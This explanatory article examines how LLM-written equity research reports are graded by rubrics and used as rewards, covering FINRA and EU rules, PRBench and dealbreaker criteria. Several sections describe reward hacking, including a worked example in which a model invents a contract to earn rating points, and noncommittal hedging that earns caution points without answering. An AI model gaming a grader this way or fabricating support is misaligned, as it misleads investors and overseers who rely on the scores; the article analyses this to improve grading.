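# Noncommittal hedging and unsupported conviction in rubric-graded investment recommendations

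## What a graded investment recommendation contains and the two ways it fails

In an equity research report, an analyst examines one listed company and advises investors to buy, hold or sell its shares. Investment banks, brokers and independent research firms publish these reports, and language models now write them too. An expert needs hours to read a report closely, so developers often have a second model grade it against a checklist. Some also use the grade to train the model that wrote the report.

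A report can earn a good grade and still fail its reader in two opposite ways. Noncommittal hedging is caveats and two-sided discussion that leave the reader with no recommendation that could prove wrong. Unsupported conviction is a firm recommendation whose stated confidence exceeds its evidence. A reader would want a calibrated call instead, which is a definite recommendation whose stated probabilities match how often such calls come true.

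### The parts of a report

There is no industry-standard format, but the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, lists the common elements in its *Equity Research Report Essentials*. The top of the report gives the rating (buy, hold or sell), the share's current price and the target price, which the analyst expects the share to reach by a stated date, usually within 12 months. A target of $120 on a share that trades at $100 implies a gain of 20% before dividends.

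The investment thesis is the argument for why a share is worth more or less than its present price. Good news about the company is not enough, because if every investor knows that a firm is growing quickly, the price probably reflects that growth already. The CFA Institute therefore asks the analyst to explain what the price does not yet reflect and what will cause it to adjust. An event that the analyst expects to move the price, such as an earnings release, a court ruling or a new contract, is called a catalyst.

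The analyst forecasts revenue, costs and profit, then feeds these forecasts into a valuation model to get from the thesis to a target price. An absolute model estimates what the company's future cash is worth today, while a relative model starts from what investors pay for each dollar of a similar company's earnings or sales. Models give different results, and the guide recommends using more than one. A section on risks covers what could prove the thesis wrong. The guide concedes that risks are often subjective and hard to quantify, which also makes this section easy to fill with generic warnings.

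The rating and the target price take up only a few words in a report of several pages, but they require an analyst's judgement and can't be copied from the company's filings. *Identification of the Most Frequently Asked Questions in Financial Analyst Reports* (Pop and Spörer, 2024) sorted the 4,964 sentences in 72 reports by human analysts according to the question each one answered. Ratings and target prices were among the five most frequent items. The other three were key financials, cash flow and revenue, which company documents supply. By Pop and Spörer's count, company documents and market databases could answer about three quarters of the questions, so a language model can assemble most of a competent-looking report without exercising any judgement.

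### From checklist to score, and from score to reward

The CFA Institute's Research Challenge, which human graders score, gives the verdict almost no weight of its own. Teams of students write a report on a company that the organisers choose, and every team must give a rating and a target price. The scoring form has 100 points: 20 each for valuation and financial analysis, 15 each for the investment summary, the risks, and environmental, social and governance matters, 10 for the industry overview and 5 for the business description. The rating has no line of its own and shares the 15 points of the investment summary with the earnings forecast, recent developments and other items. The *Grader Guidelines* add that teams "are not expected to make a bold stock call" and that graders should judge the research and the reasoning. This is sensible for students, since one share's price over a few months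 depends heavily on luck.

That form is a coarse rubric, a rubric being a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores an answer. Rubrics for language models are usually finer. Each criterion describes something that an answer either does or does not do, such as giving a target price with a date. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that reads the answer, decides yes or no for each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, turned those decisions into a score by taking the weighted share of criteria met:

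score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. In this version of their method, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

Suppose a rubric for stock reports had one criterion of each type: the report gives a rating (essential), discusses risks (important), compares the company with its peers (optional) and avoids invented facts (pitfall). The weights sum to 2.9. A report that fails only to give a rating scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, and one that fails only by inventing facts scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. Either report loses about a third of the marks, and would lose less under a longer rubric; Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics with 7 to 20 items. To keep such reports from scoring this well, a rubric can include a dealbreaker, a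 criterion that removes or caps the credit for all the others if the report fails it.

The same score can serve as a reward, the number that training teaches a model to increase. For each question the model under training writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores every answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely, and the loop continues with more questions. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the push on answer i is

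Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the answer's own reward. An answer therefore need not be good for training to reinforce it; it only has to beat the others in its group. If half the answers in a group hedge and score 0.70, and the other half commit and score 0.65, training moves the model towards hedging. Because the formula divides by the spread, that gap of 0.05 pushes as hard as a gap of 0.5 would.

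The attraction of rubrics in finance is that no automatic test can mark most answers right or wrong, as a test suite marks computer code. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, faced this problem at the fund manager Vanguard. Their task was humbler than recommending shares: they trained a model to rewrite search queries. They distilled experts' judgements of roughly 100 examples into a rubric and combined it with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. An all-or-nothing reward produced differing scores, and so something to learn from, in only 6.5% of groups. The graded reward did so in 44%. (A stock recommendation does get a verdict from the market in the end, but months later and mixed with a good deal of chance.)

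A rubric score is a stand-in for quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) warns that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect stand-in leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality does not. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases (such as a preference for long answers) and noise. Training can raise the bias term instead of quality. Judges of stock reports also differ widely in reliability. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a JPMorgan Chase study by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, compared three models with human experts as judges of reports about eight companies. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%. Both models date from 2025, and the sample is small.

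A better judge does not help where the rubric has gaps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models, when given the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and a boilerplate disclaimer can count. They point out that a rubric can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should include far more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead or sound overconfident.

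They present this link as a correlation, and they graded no stock reports. If finance rubrics have the same imbalance, though, it could contribute to both failures. Caveats are easy to add, and so are a rating and a target price when the rubric asks for them but no criterion tests whether they are supported.

### Uncertainty, refusal and the hold rating

An analyst can state a good deal of uncertainty and still make a decision, for example by writing that a share is worth 120 dollars, with one chance in four that it falls below 80. An analyst who gives no rating has declined to decide, but a hold is a rating. *Buy, Hold, Sell* (2026), a guide from the American broker Schwab, describes a hold as the view that a share does well enough to keep but does not merit further investment.

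A later share price can count against a hold, but not against a refusal. Haque and colleagues penalise a hold if the share goes on to beat or trail the S&P 500 index by more than 5%. Holds are also common. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) counted 12,840 analyst ratings on companies in the index, of which 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells.

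Analysts probably mean some of those holds as sells. Pop and Spörer review research on analysts' reluctance to publish negative ratings, which one study traced to their banks' business with the companies being rated. An interviewee in Kiplinger's *What Analyst Ratings Really Mean* calls a cut from buy to hold "a very strong sell".

Scoring conventions can also make hedging and conviction harder to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, logged daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, 97.0% of the results were unanimous buys. Because Zhang counts only buys and sells as calls, this figure doesn't measure how often a model avoided taking a side, and it may overstate the models' conviction. Haque and colleagues likewise exclude holds from directional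 accuracy, the share of buy and sell ratings after which the price moved in the implied direction. When holds are excluded, a model can protect its accuracy by holding whenever it is unsure.

A model can have an honest reason to decline, because it often knows nothing about the person asking, and someone who needs the money for next month's rent should not buy even an underpriced share. The SEC's *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an alert from the US securities regulator, tells investors to check whether an investment suits their own financial circumstances. But published ratings don't take those circumstances into account, as Schwab notes of its own. A rating concerns whether the share is worth more than its price, and "It depends on your situation" leaves that question unanswered, even though it is a fair reply about suitability.

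Even when a model has the client's details, it may use few of them. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reconstructed how models divided clients' money between shares, bonds and cash. For most models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income carried almost none. The study did not cover single shares, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model which defers to "your circumstances" would make much use of them even if it knew them.

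Another honest reason to refuse a recommendation is that the analyst has no edge over the market. According to Schwab's *Getting Started with Equity Research Reports*, the information in research reports is in most cases already reflected in the share price. An analyst who has read only what everyone else has read may rightly conclude that the market's estimate is as good as any. That conclusion is close to a hold, though, because it means the share is worth about what it costs. US rules allow a firm to publish a report with no rating, but any rating it publishes needs a reasonable basis. An analyst who honestly refuses gives the reason and says what information would remove it, and a reader can check both.

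### Three answers about one share

Take a fictional share that trades at 100 dollars, and a user who asks three models for an investment recommendation.

Answer A lists the company's strengths and risks and concludes that the decision depends on the investor. Every sentence in it may be true, but the user asked for a recommendation on the share, and no later price could show that Answer A was wrong. Its conclusion would be reasonable if she had asked whether the share suited her savings without describing them.

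Answer B is a buy with a target price of 160, and it cites a large new contract as the catalyst, but the contract does not exist. The answer gives a verdict, a number and a reason for the market to re-price the share, and a reader who does not look for the contract will not notice the problem. The share might still reach 160 for some other reason, but the support would be just as false. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested four models and found that outdated or hallucinated information, among other errors, undermined their stock recommendations. It also found that models could outperform the market under proper guidance and supervision, so the willingness to recommend was not itself the fault.

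Answer C is also a buy, with a target price of 110 dollars. The target is the weighted average of a bear case of 70 dollars (25% likely), a base case of 110 (50%) and a bull case of 150 (25%), and the answer lists the developments that would change the recommendation. The reader learns what to do and that there is an estimated one-in-four chance of losing 30%. Answer C is only just a buy, because Haque and colleagues count a valuation as a buy from 1.10 times the current price upwards, and a target of 109 would have made it a hold. A single answer also can't show whether the 25% is right. A model could learn to add three scenarios to a report as mechanically as it adds caveats, so only a record of results over many such calls could show whether they are calibrated.

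Graders may favour different answers among the three, depending on whether they look for balance, a usable verdict, true facts or a profit a few months later.

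## What regulators and clients ask of human analysts

Human analysts must follow rules about what a published recommendation contains, and they write for clients who can stop paying for research they don't use. The American and European rules penalise unsupported conviction but don't require an analyst to give a verdict. That leaves it to clients to punish noncommittal hedging, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

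### What the law requires of a published recommendation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States, and its Rule 2241, *Research Analysts and Research Reports*, covers the equity research they publish. The rule requires firms to have policies reasonably designed to ensure that any recommendation, rating or target price has a reasonable basis. Those policies must also be designed to ensure that each one comes with a clear explanation of any valuation method and a fair presentation of the risks that could keep the share from reaching its target.

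A firm has to meet all of these requirements. It cannot compensate for a rating without a basis by listing many risks, or for omitted risks by doing a careful valuation. Under a weighted rubric, by contrast, a report can fail one criterion and make up the points on others.

The European Union regulates investment recommendations under its market abuse law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) requires anyone who produces them to take reasonable care to present the information objectively, and to disclose conflicts of interest. More specifically, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) requires producers to separate facts from interpretations, estimates and opinions, to label forecasts and target prices as such, and to state the material assumptions behind them.

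Investment firms and people who present themselves as financial experts must also include a risk warning with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a valuation changes when its assumptions do. An analyst might write, for example, that a share is worth $110 if sales grow by 8% a year but only $92 if they grow by 5%. Some analysts go further and value separate bull, base and bear cases. A sensitivity analysis is harder to fill with boilerplate than an ordinary risk section because it shows how each risk would affect the valuation.

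| | FINRA Rule 2241 | EU Regulation 2016/958 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reliable information behind stated facts; a reasonable basis for any rating or target | Reliable sources, or a clear note where a source is in doubt; substantiation if the regulator asks |
| Risks | Fair presentation of what could prevent the rating or target from coming true | Appropriate risk warning with a sensitivity analysis |
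| Meaning of ratings | Definition of each rating, with its time horizon and any benchmark | Explanation of the recommendation and the length of the investment |
| Spread of ratings | Percentages of buys, holds and sells in every report that has a rating | Quarterly figures for the proportions of buys, holds and sells |
| Past calls | Chart of the firm's ratings and targets against the share price, for up to three years | List of all recommendations from the past 12 months, with targets and prices at the time |

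Of the three fictional answers about a 100-dollar share, the buy recommendation based on an invented contract is the kind of report these rules are meant to stop. The answer that lists strengths and risks but leaves the decision to the reader would probably comply if its facts were reliable, because it has no rating or price target for a firm to support.

FINRA does require a rating in one situation, when a firm stops covering a company. The firm must send clients a final report with a final rating or, if that is impracticable, tell them why it is stopping. Otherwise an analyst could stop covering a share after a bad call without telling clients.

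FINRA also requires the definition of each rating to match its plain meaning, so a firm can't define "hold" to mean "sell". A firm may publish one report for long-term investors and another for short-term traders, with different ratings on the same share, if each rating fits its own system and the firm warns clients that the two may differ. Readers therefore need to know the analyst's time horizon to interpret a "buy" rating.

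A reader can use the records of past calls to work out how often shares that a firm rated a buy went up. But neither set of rules requires analysts to give probabilities, so the reader can't tell from the records whether an analyst's calls are calibrated.

### Published research and personal advice

None of these rules asks whether a share suits the person who reads the report. That duty belongs to personal advice, which EU law treats as a separate service. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, sets out five tests, and a service counts as investment advice only if it meets all of them:

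- The firm makes a recommendation, openly or by implication.
- The recommendation concerns a transaction in a particular financial instrument.
- The firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances.
- It does not go exclusively to the public.
- The client receives it as an investor, a potential investor or an agent for one.

ESMA classes investment research as a general recommendation, meant for the public and not based on any one person's circumstances. A chatbot that discusses a share with one user is closer to giving advice. ESMA's guidance covers automated systems as well as human advisers, and a recommendation to hold a share or not to buy it can count as advice, as can a recommendation to buy. Facts given without comment or value judgement are not a recommendation, but they can become one if the firm stresses one product's advantages in a way that steers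 the client towards it.

ESMA grants that disclaimers have some use, but if a firm tells a client that a product suits her needs, adding that this is not advice is unlikely to stop the statement from counting as advice. A rubric criterion that rewards the words "this is not financial advice" may therefore reward a sentence with little legal effect, at least in the EU. To avoid giving advice, a firm has to stop its model from judging whether a product suits a client, but the model can still rate shares.

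### Few sell ratings, and holds in their place

Firms have to disclose the distribution of their ratings, which is skewed toward buys. In Butters's June 2026 count of ratings on S&P 500 companies, buys outnumbered sells by twelve to one, and the share of buys was on course to be the second-highest for any month-end since at least 2010. Bad news changes the mix less than one might expect. In September 2022, when earnings estimates were falling and fears of a recession were rising, Butters counted 55.6% buys and 5.7% sells. A sell rating on a large company can be rare enough to make a headline, as in Thoelcke's *Only One Analyst Rates Nvidia a Sell* (2026).

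Buy ratings could be common partly for innocent reasons. If a broker defines a buy as a share it expects to rise, most shares may deserve that rating in a good year. Analysts may also choose to cover companies they like.

Regulators have long worried that banks' business with the companies they rate inflates the ratings. Twelve investment banks settled with the SEC and other authorities in 2003 and 2004 and accepted restrictions on contact between analysts and investment bankers. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed in December 2025 to end the remaining restrictions, subject to court approval, partly because FINRA Rule 2241 now deals with the same conflicts. The rule bars firms from promising favourable ratings to win business, and from letting investment bankers review reports before publication or influence analysts' pay. Ratings are still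 lopsided after two decades of such restrictions, so either the restrictions haven't removed the pressure or something else also pushes ratings up.

Analysts seem to express much of their pessimism through hold ratings. In Butters' 2026 count, consumer staples (makers of food and household goods) had the lowest share of buy ratings of any sector, at 43% against 59% for the whole index. Extra holds accounted for about 13 points of that roughly 17-point gap, and extra sells for only 4. This fits the remark by Kiplinger's interviewee that a cut from buy to hold is a strong sell signal, though we can't tell from sector totals what any analyst privately thought.

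An analyst who writes "hold" but means "sell" is hedging in a way that only insiders can understand. This is hard to reconcile with FINRA's requirement that firms' policies promote research reflecting analysts' "truly held opinions". A model trained on such reports could learn to do the same, and a grader that takes every "hold" literally would miss it.

### How often shares reach their target prices

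Target prices also tend to be optimistic. *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports* (Asquith, Mikhail and Au, 2005) studied 1,126 reports that top-ranked American analysts wrote between 1997 and 1999. Shares reached the target price within 12 months in about 54% of cases. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Exhibit Differential Target Price Forecasting Ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) examined a much larger sample from 2000 to 2009. The targets implied returns that were on average about 15 percentage points higher than the actual returns. Shares were at or above the target at the end of the 12 months in 38% of cases, and at some point during the 12 months in 64%.

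Hit rates depend heavily on how a hit is defined, as the gap between 38% and 64% shows. If a share price followed a random walk with no upward or downward trend, it would touch a given higher level during the year about twice as often as it would end the year above it. An analyst therefore needs no skill to benefit from the looser definition. Hit rates also reward targets set close to the current price. A target of $101 on a $100 share will nearly always succeed but gives the reader almost no information. A grader could reduce this problem by measuring how far the final price was from the target.

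Analysts are also slow to change their price targets. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, collected 41,640 reports on 1,807 US-listed companies from one global brokerage, published between January 2017 and August 2026. They left out revisions of 50% or more. Analysts kept the previous target in 62.6% of the reports, raised it in 22.6% and lowered it in 14.8%. When they changed it, the median change was 7.5%.

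The changes also tend to come in runs. After raising a target, the brokerage's analysts raised it again in the next report 37% of the time, compared with 23% after leaving it unchanged. Cuts tended to follow cuts too. If each target fully reflected the analyst's view at the time, the direction of the next change should be hard to predict. Analysts may adjust their targets in steps, holding back part of each change of mind, but trends in share prices could produce a similar pattern.

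Some of what analysts hold back may appear in the text of their reports. Kim and Lim had a language model answer ten questions about each report, such as whether the analyst expected margins to improve, with the target price and the company's name hidden. The answers slightly improved predictions of the next revision. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.621 to 0.640 for increases and from 0.579 to 0.612 for cuts.

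Kim and Lim also scored neutrality and silence differently. A report that called the outlook balanced got a zero on a question, while a report that did not discuss it got no score. For the prediction, they then replaced the blanks with zeros, and found that other treatments worked about as well. A grader of investment reports likewise needs to distinguish hold ratings from refusals to rate.

### Whether clients want the rating or the reasoning

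FINRA gives clients some say in what analysts earn. At firms with more than a small investment banking business, a committee must review each lead analyst's pay at least once a year. It must consider the quality of the research, the correlation between the analyst's recommendations and the performance of the shares, and the analyst's ratings from clients, the sales force and peers. FINRA doesn't set weights for these factors, so an analyst whose recommendations are mediocre could still be paid well for writing reports that clients find useful.

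Many clients seem to care more about an analyst's written report than about the recommendation. *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (Lv, 2024) notes that the annual survey by the magazine *Institutional Investor* consistently ranks written reports above ratings, earnings forecasts and target prices. A conference poster by Lv quotes the fund manager David Dreman: "We use analyst information, but we don't use the recommendations very often."

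Lv also tested which parts of a report are associated with share price movements, whereas surveys and remarks record what investors believe they use. A language model converted the text of 122,252 reports on companies in the S&P 100 index, from 2000 to 2023, into lists of numbers representing each report's meaning. Lv trained statistical models to link those numbers to the share's abnormal return (its return beyond what the market would explain) over the three days around publication, then tested the models on reports not used in training. The text explained 10.2% of the variation in these returns, more than the analysts' numerical revisions did, and the two together explained 15.6%.

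The numbers still add information. Lv estimated that a trader who learned a report's contents shortly before publication could expect to earn 0.34 million dollars from the numbers, 0.38 million from the text and 0.47 million from both. Since the combination is worth far less than the sum, the text and numbers must largely contain the same information. The text had no explanatory power in reports that merely repeated an earlier earnings forecast, so it seems to matter most when the analyst has changed her mind. Many reports also follow earnings announcements, when the share price would have moved anyway. Lv took account of what companies said on their earnings calls, which reduces that problem but probably doesn't remove it.

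The text of analysts' reports can also help predict returns over longer periods. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, used the text of 1.2 million reports on companies in the S&P 1500 index to predict returns over the following 12 months. A simulated portfolio bought the shares whose reports had the most favourable predictions and bet against those with the least favourable. From 2005 to 2023 it earned an average of 1.04% a month, or 0.68% after adjustment for standard risk factors. The text still predicted returns when Lv controlled for changes in ratings, earnings forecasts and target prices.

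Lv then divided the text by topic and measured how much the portfolio gained, on average, from adding each topic to every possible combination of the others. The most valuable passages were those in which analysts committed to a view of the future. Forward-looking discussion of growth, valuation and investment opportunities made up only 15% of the content but accounted for 41% of the portfolio's return relative to its risk. Financial analysis, the most common kind of content, accounted for 16%, which Lv attributes to share prices absorbing financial data quickly.

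The predictions worked best after bad news, including downgrades. In one of Lv's examples, an analyst cut a company's rating but called its shares an attractive long-term investment, while warning that the industry's downturn made further earnings surprises more likely in the near term. These are two views about different periods, and later events could prove either wrong, but a hurried grader might mark them down as noncommittal.

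Ratings and target prices move markets too. In the earlier research that Lv reviews, Barber and colleagues (2001) found that portfolios built on analysts' consensus ratings earned abnormal returns. Brav and Lehavy (2003) found that when a target price increase was one standard deviation larger, the share's abnormal return that day was 2.9 percentage points higher. Green (2006) found that traders with early access to rating changes could earn 1.02% in two days by buying after upgrades, and 1.50% by short selling after downgrades.

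Much of this evidence concerns changes in a rating or target. A language model that writes a single report about a share has no earlier rating or target to revise, so its readers don't get that signal. Lv's work also doesn't show that prose is enough without a verdict. Lv matched the reports to ratings, earnings forecasts and target prices, so the text came from analysts who made definite predictions as part of their job. It is unclear how useful the same prose would be from an author who never had to reach a verdict.

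### Fund managers, retail investors and committees

Fund managers have the strongest case for caring more about the reasoning than the rating. They have their own valuation models, can compare several brokers' reports and make the final decision themselves. They can disagree with a rating and still learn from the argument behind it. The *Institutional Investor* survey and Dreman's remark both reflect this kind of reader.

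Retail investors are in a weaker position because many can't rebuild a valuation, and some see only the rating and target price on a broker's app. A confident call with invented support is more likely to mislead them because they are less likely to check it, and "it depends on your situation" helps them less because they have less information to use when deciding for themselves. ESMA makes a related distinction, noting that firms can often rely more on professional clients to understand whether they are receiving advice. Retail investors who read about an upgrade in the next day's news also miss most of the two-day returns in Green's study.

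An investment committee votes on whether to approve purchases for a fund or an endowment. It needs a definite proposal, including the price above which the purchase no longer makes sense, and the best objections to it, so that sceptical members can test the proposal. Of the three groups, committees probably come closest to wanting what FINRA requires of a rated report.

A rubric that gives the rating few points, as the CFA Institute's form for students does, could therefore suit fund managers but poorly reflect what the other two groups need.

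## PRBench: adding up points for caution and for usable advice

A developer can serve different readers by writing a separate rubric for each question. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,100 questions in finance and law. Scale AI released the benchmark, short for Professional Reasoning Bench, in November 2025, and the paper appeared at ACL, a leading language technology conference, in July 2026.

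The finance part has 600 questions and 10,264 criteria. Its contributors hold a master's degree or the CFA charter, or have at least six years' experience, and they wrote questions that they or their clients would ask. They designed the questions so that a model could answer by reasoning, without looking anything up, so PRBench doesn't test whether a model can recommend a share at today's price. It scores caution and usefulness in separate categories and then adds them into one score, so points for one can make up for a lack of the other.

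### Criteria for caution and criteria for usefulness

Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, each with a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to +10. A weight of +8 or more marks something the answer needs in order to address the question. A weight of −8 or less marks an error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

Every finance criterion also belongs to one of seven categories, three of which relate directly to hedging and conviction. The examples in the table come from a sample question about how a bank can keep enough cash available in a crisis.

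| Category | What earns points | Example and weight |
|---|---|---|
| Handling Uncertainty | Dealing with incomplete or ambiguous information by highlighting assumptions, proposing clarifying questions or presenting alternative scenarios | States at least five of seven listed assumptions (+7) |
| Practical Utility | Concrete guidance the user can act on, such as next steps, strategies or checklists | Gives at least three numerical early-warning triggers (+10) |
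| Risk and Regulatory Disclosure | Describing financial or compliance risks connected to the request or to the methods in the answer | Mentions at least two of four payment deadlines (+6) |

The other four categories are financial accuracy, process transparency, supplemental insight and instruction following.

Under these definitions, an answer can earn points for both caution and usefulness by stating its assumptions, describing two scenarios and still telling the user what to do. But a model that asks a clarifying question instead of answering may earn a few points for handling uncertainty and will lose most of the others.

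The balance between the categories depends on the expert who writes the rubric. In the sample about the bank, the user asks for warning triggers and "exact steps", and the rubric accordingly assigns 75 of its 124 points to practical utility, 7 to handling uncertainty and 6 to risk disclosure. An answer that listed no assumptions could still score 94%.

This rubric also does little to discourage unsupported conviction. It has no negative criteria, so an answer that met all 17 criteria would get full marks even if it also relied on a lending facility that doesn't exist. One criterion awards 9 points for stating that the warning triggers were chosen by working back from the point of failure, and a model can state this without having chosen them that way.

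The paper's sample from law comes closer to requiring a definite answer. A client faces a felony charge for filming a police officer, and the user asks for the best defence strategy. The rubric awards 10 points for recommending dismissal of the indictment on First Amendment grounds and 8 for predicting that the charge will probably be dismissed. An answer that only set out both sides would earn none of these points. The rubric also deducts points for mentioning stock defences such as the right to a speedy trial, which discourages a model from listing everything that might apply.

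Neither sample is about a stock, and neither penalises an answer merely for making a recommendation. An expert writing a PRBench rubric for a stock question could give 10 points for a clear rating or no points for it.

### The score and the judge

The score for one answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the error it describes, and it loses points according to the criterion's weight. In the formula that Gunjal and colleagues used, an answer instead earned points by avoiding a pitfall. An answer with enough errors can score below zero on PRBench and pull down the model's average. A model's overall score is the mean over all questions, or zero if the mean is negative.

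OpenAI's o4-mini judges each criterion separately. To choose the judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate models grade answers to 101 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.589 between the two experts. Scale Labs gives the percentage agreement as 80.2% for the judge and 79.6% for the experts.

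The judge is about as reliable as a second expert, and either would disagree with the first expert on about one decision in five. These figures pool every kind of criterion, but graders of a stock report would probably agree far more often on whether it contains a rating than on whether its risk section covers the material risks.

Invented facts are even harder to cover in a rubric. PRBench requires each criterion to include all the information the judge needs, which makes judging more consistent, but an expert can't list in advance every contract, product launch or court ruling that a model might make up. A general criterion such as "the response cites an event that did not happen" would leave the judge to check whether the event happened.

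### GPT-5 led on both counts

In the original tests, GPT-5 Pro had the best finance score, 0.51 on all 600 questions. The best score on the 300 hardest was 0.39. Models have since improved, and by October 2026 Scale Labs ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in finance with 59.5 out of 100.

Akyürek and colleagues also compared six leading models by category. GPT-5 scored highest in both Handling Uncertainty and Practical Utility, in finance as well as in law. This counts against a necessary trade-off between caution and usable advice, which would tend to put different models first in the two categories. GPT-5 didn't earn its scores by writing the most, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best ones.

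This result compares different models, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model. GPT-5 also led in financial accuracy, and a model that is better at finance overall can do well in both categories. To test for a trade-off, researchers would need to instruct or train one model to be bolder and see whether its uncertainty score fell.

In its summary, Scale AI describes Handling Uncertainty as a clear weak point for all five models it shows, while models did relatively well on practical utility. A model could warn in every paragraph that markets are unpredictable and still score badly for handling uncertainty, because generic caveats earn almost nothing under a criterion that asks for five of seven particular assumptions. The low scores therefore don't necessarily show that models hedge too little.

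The category scores need some care for another reason. A category may contain only negative criteria for a given question, in which case the usual formula would divide by zero. For these comparisons, Akyürek and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1:

category score = (sum of the weights met + N) / (P + N)

Here P is the total of the positive weights and N is the absolute total of the negative ones. Saying little is safer on this scale than on the main one. If a category has 12 positive points and 8 negative ones, a blank answer scores 8/20, or 0.40, because it makes none of the listed errors.

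Newer or more capable models don't always score higher on PRBench. On Scale Labs' law leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 43.1 points, while the much older GPT-5 has 49.0. The leaderboard doesn't explain the gap, but newer models may leave out details that earn rubric points. Results in finance may differ.

### How caution pays for a missing verdict

The three fictional answers about a 100-dollar share show what adding up points can do. The illustrative rubric below uses PRBench's formula and range of weights but does not come from PRBench, whose rules would split the first criterion in two.

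Suppose each answer is a full report. Answer A says the decision depends on the investor. It discusses the risks, describes what might happen if demand rises or falls, and states its assumptions. Answer B recommends buying because of an invented contract, and shows a valuation and the assumptions behind it. Answer C recommends buying and gives three weighted scenarios, the risks, a valuation and its assumptions.

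| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives a rating and a target price | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shows the valuation | +7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Describes the material risks | +7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Presents alternative scenarios | +6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| States its assumptions | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Notes whether the share suits the investor | +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cites an invented catalyst | −8 | 0 | 0 or −8 | 0 |
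| **Total out of 40** | | **23** | **22 or 14** | **40** |
| **Score** | | **0.575** | **0.55 or 0.35** | **1.00** |

Answer A gets more than half the marks without answering the question. It loses 10 points for giving no rating, but its scenarios and its remark about suitability together earn 11.

Answer A and Answer B also score almost the same when the judge misses the fabrication. If the expert had given the rating 12 points instead of 10, Answer B would have won by 24 points to 23. An expert choosing between 10 and 12 is unlikely to realise that the choice determines whether an evasive answer beats a fabricated one.

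The best answer scores highest by a wide margin. Training a model on this score would push it in the right direction if the model could write Answer C. The score becomes a problem when the model can't support a rating, either because the evidence is missing or because the model isn't good enough at valuation.

Such a model could raise Answer A's score by adding a buy rating, a target price and a valuation, all based on a contract that doesn't exist. The result, Answer D, gains 17 points for the rating and the valuation, and loses 8 if the judge notices the invention. It therefore scores 0.80 if the judge catches it and 1.00 if not, both well above the 0.575 for the honest version.

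A penalty deters invention only if its size times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. Here the penalty would have to be more than 17 points if the judge caught every invention, and more than 34 if it caught half. PRBench's largest penalty for a single criterion is 10.

### Dealbreakers

Suppose the illustrative rubric has two dealbreakers, one for a missing rating and one for an invented fact, and failing either reduces the score to zero. Answer A falls from 0.575 to 0. Answer B gets 0 if the judge catches the invention but keeps its 0.55 if not. Answer C still gets 1.00. (A milder dealbreaker only caps the grade, as Deep FinResearch Bench does with reports that lack scenarios.)

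The second version of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark (2026) uses dealbreakers of this kind. Its 927 questions cover the work of junior analysts, such as comparing a company's results with its own forecasts, and the model being tested can search company filings and the web. Experts divided each question's rubric into weighted checks and marked some of them as dealbreakers, meaning facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must get right. An answer that fails any dealbreaker gets no credit, and otherwise its score is the weighted average of its checks. Three models from different companies grade each answer.

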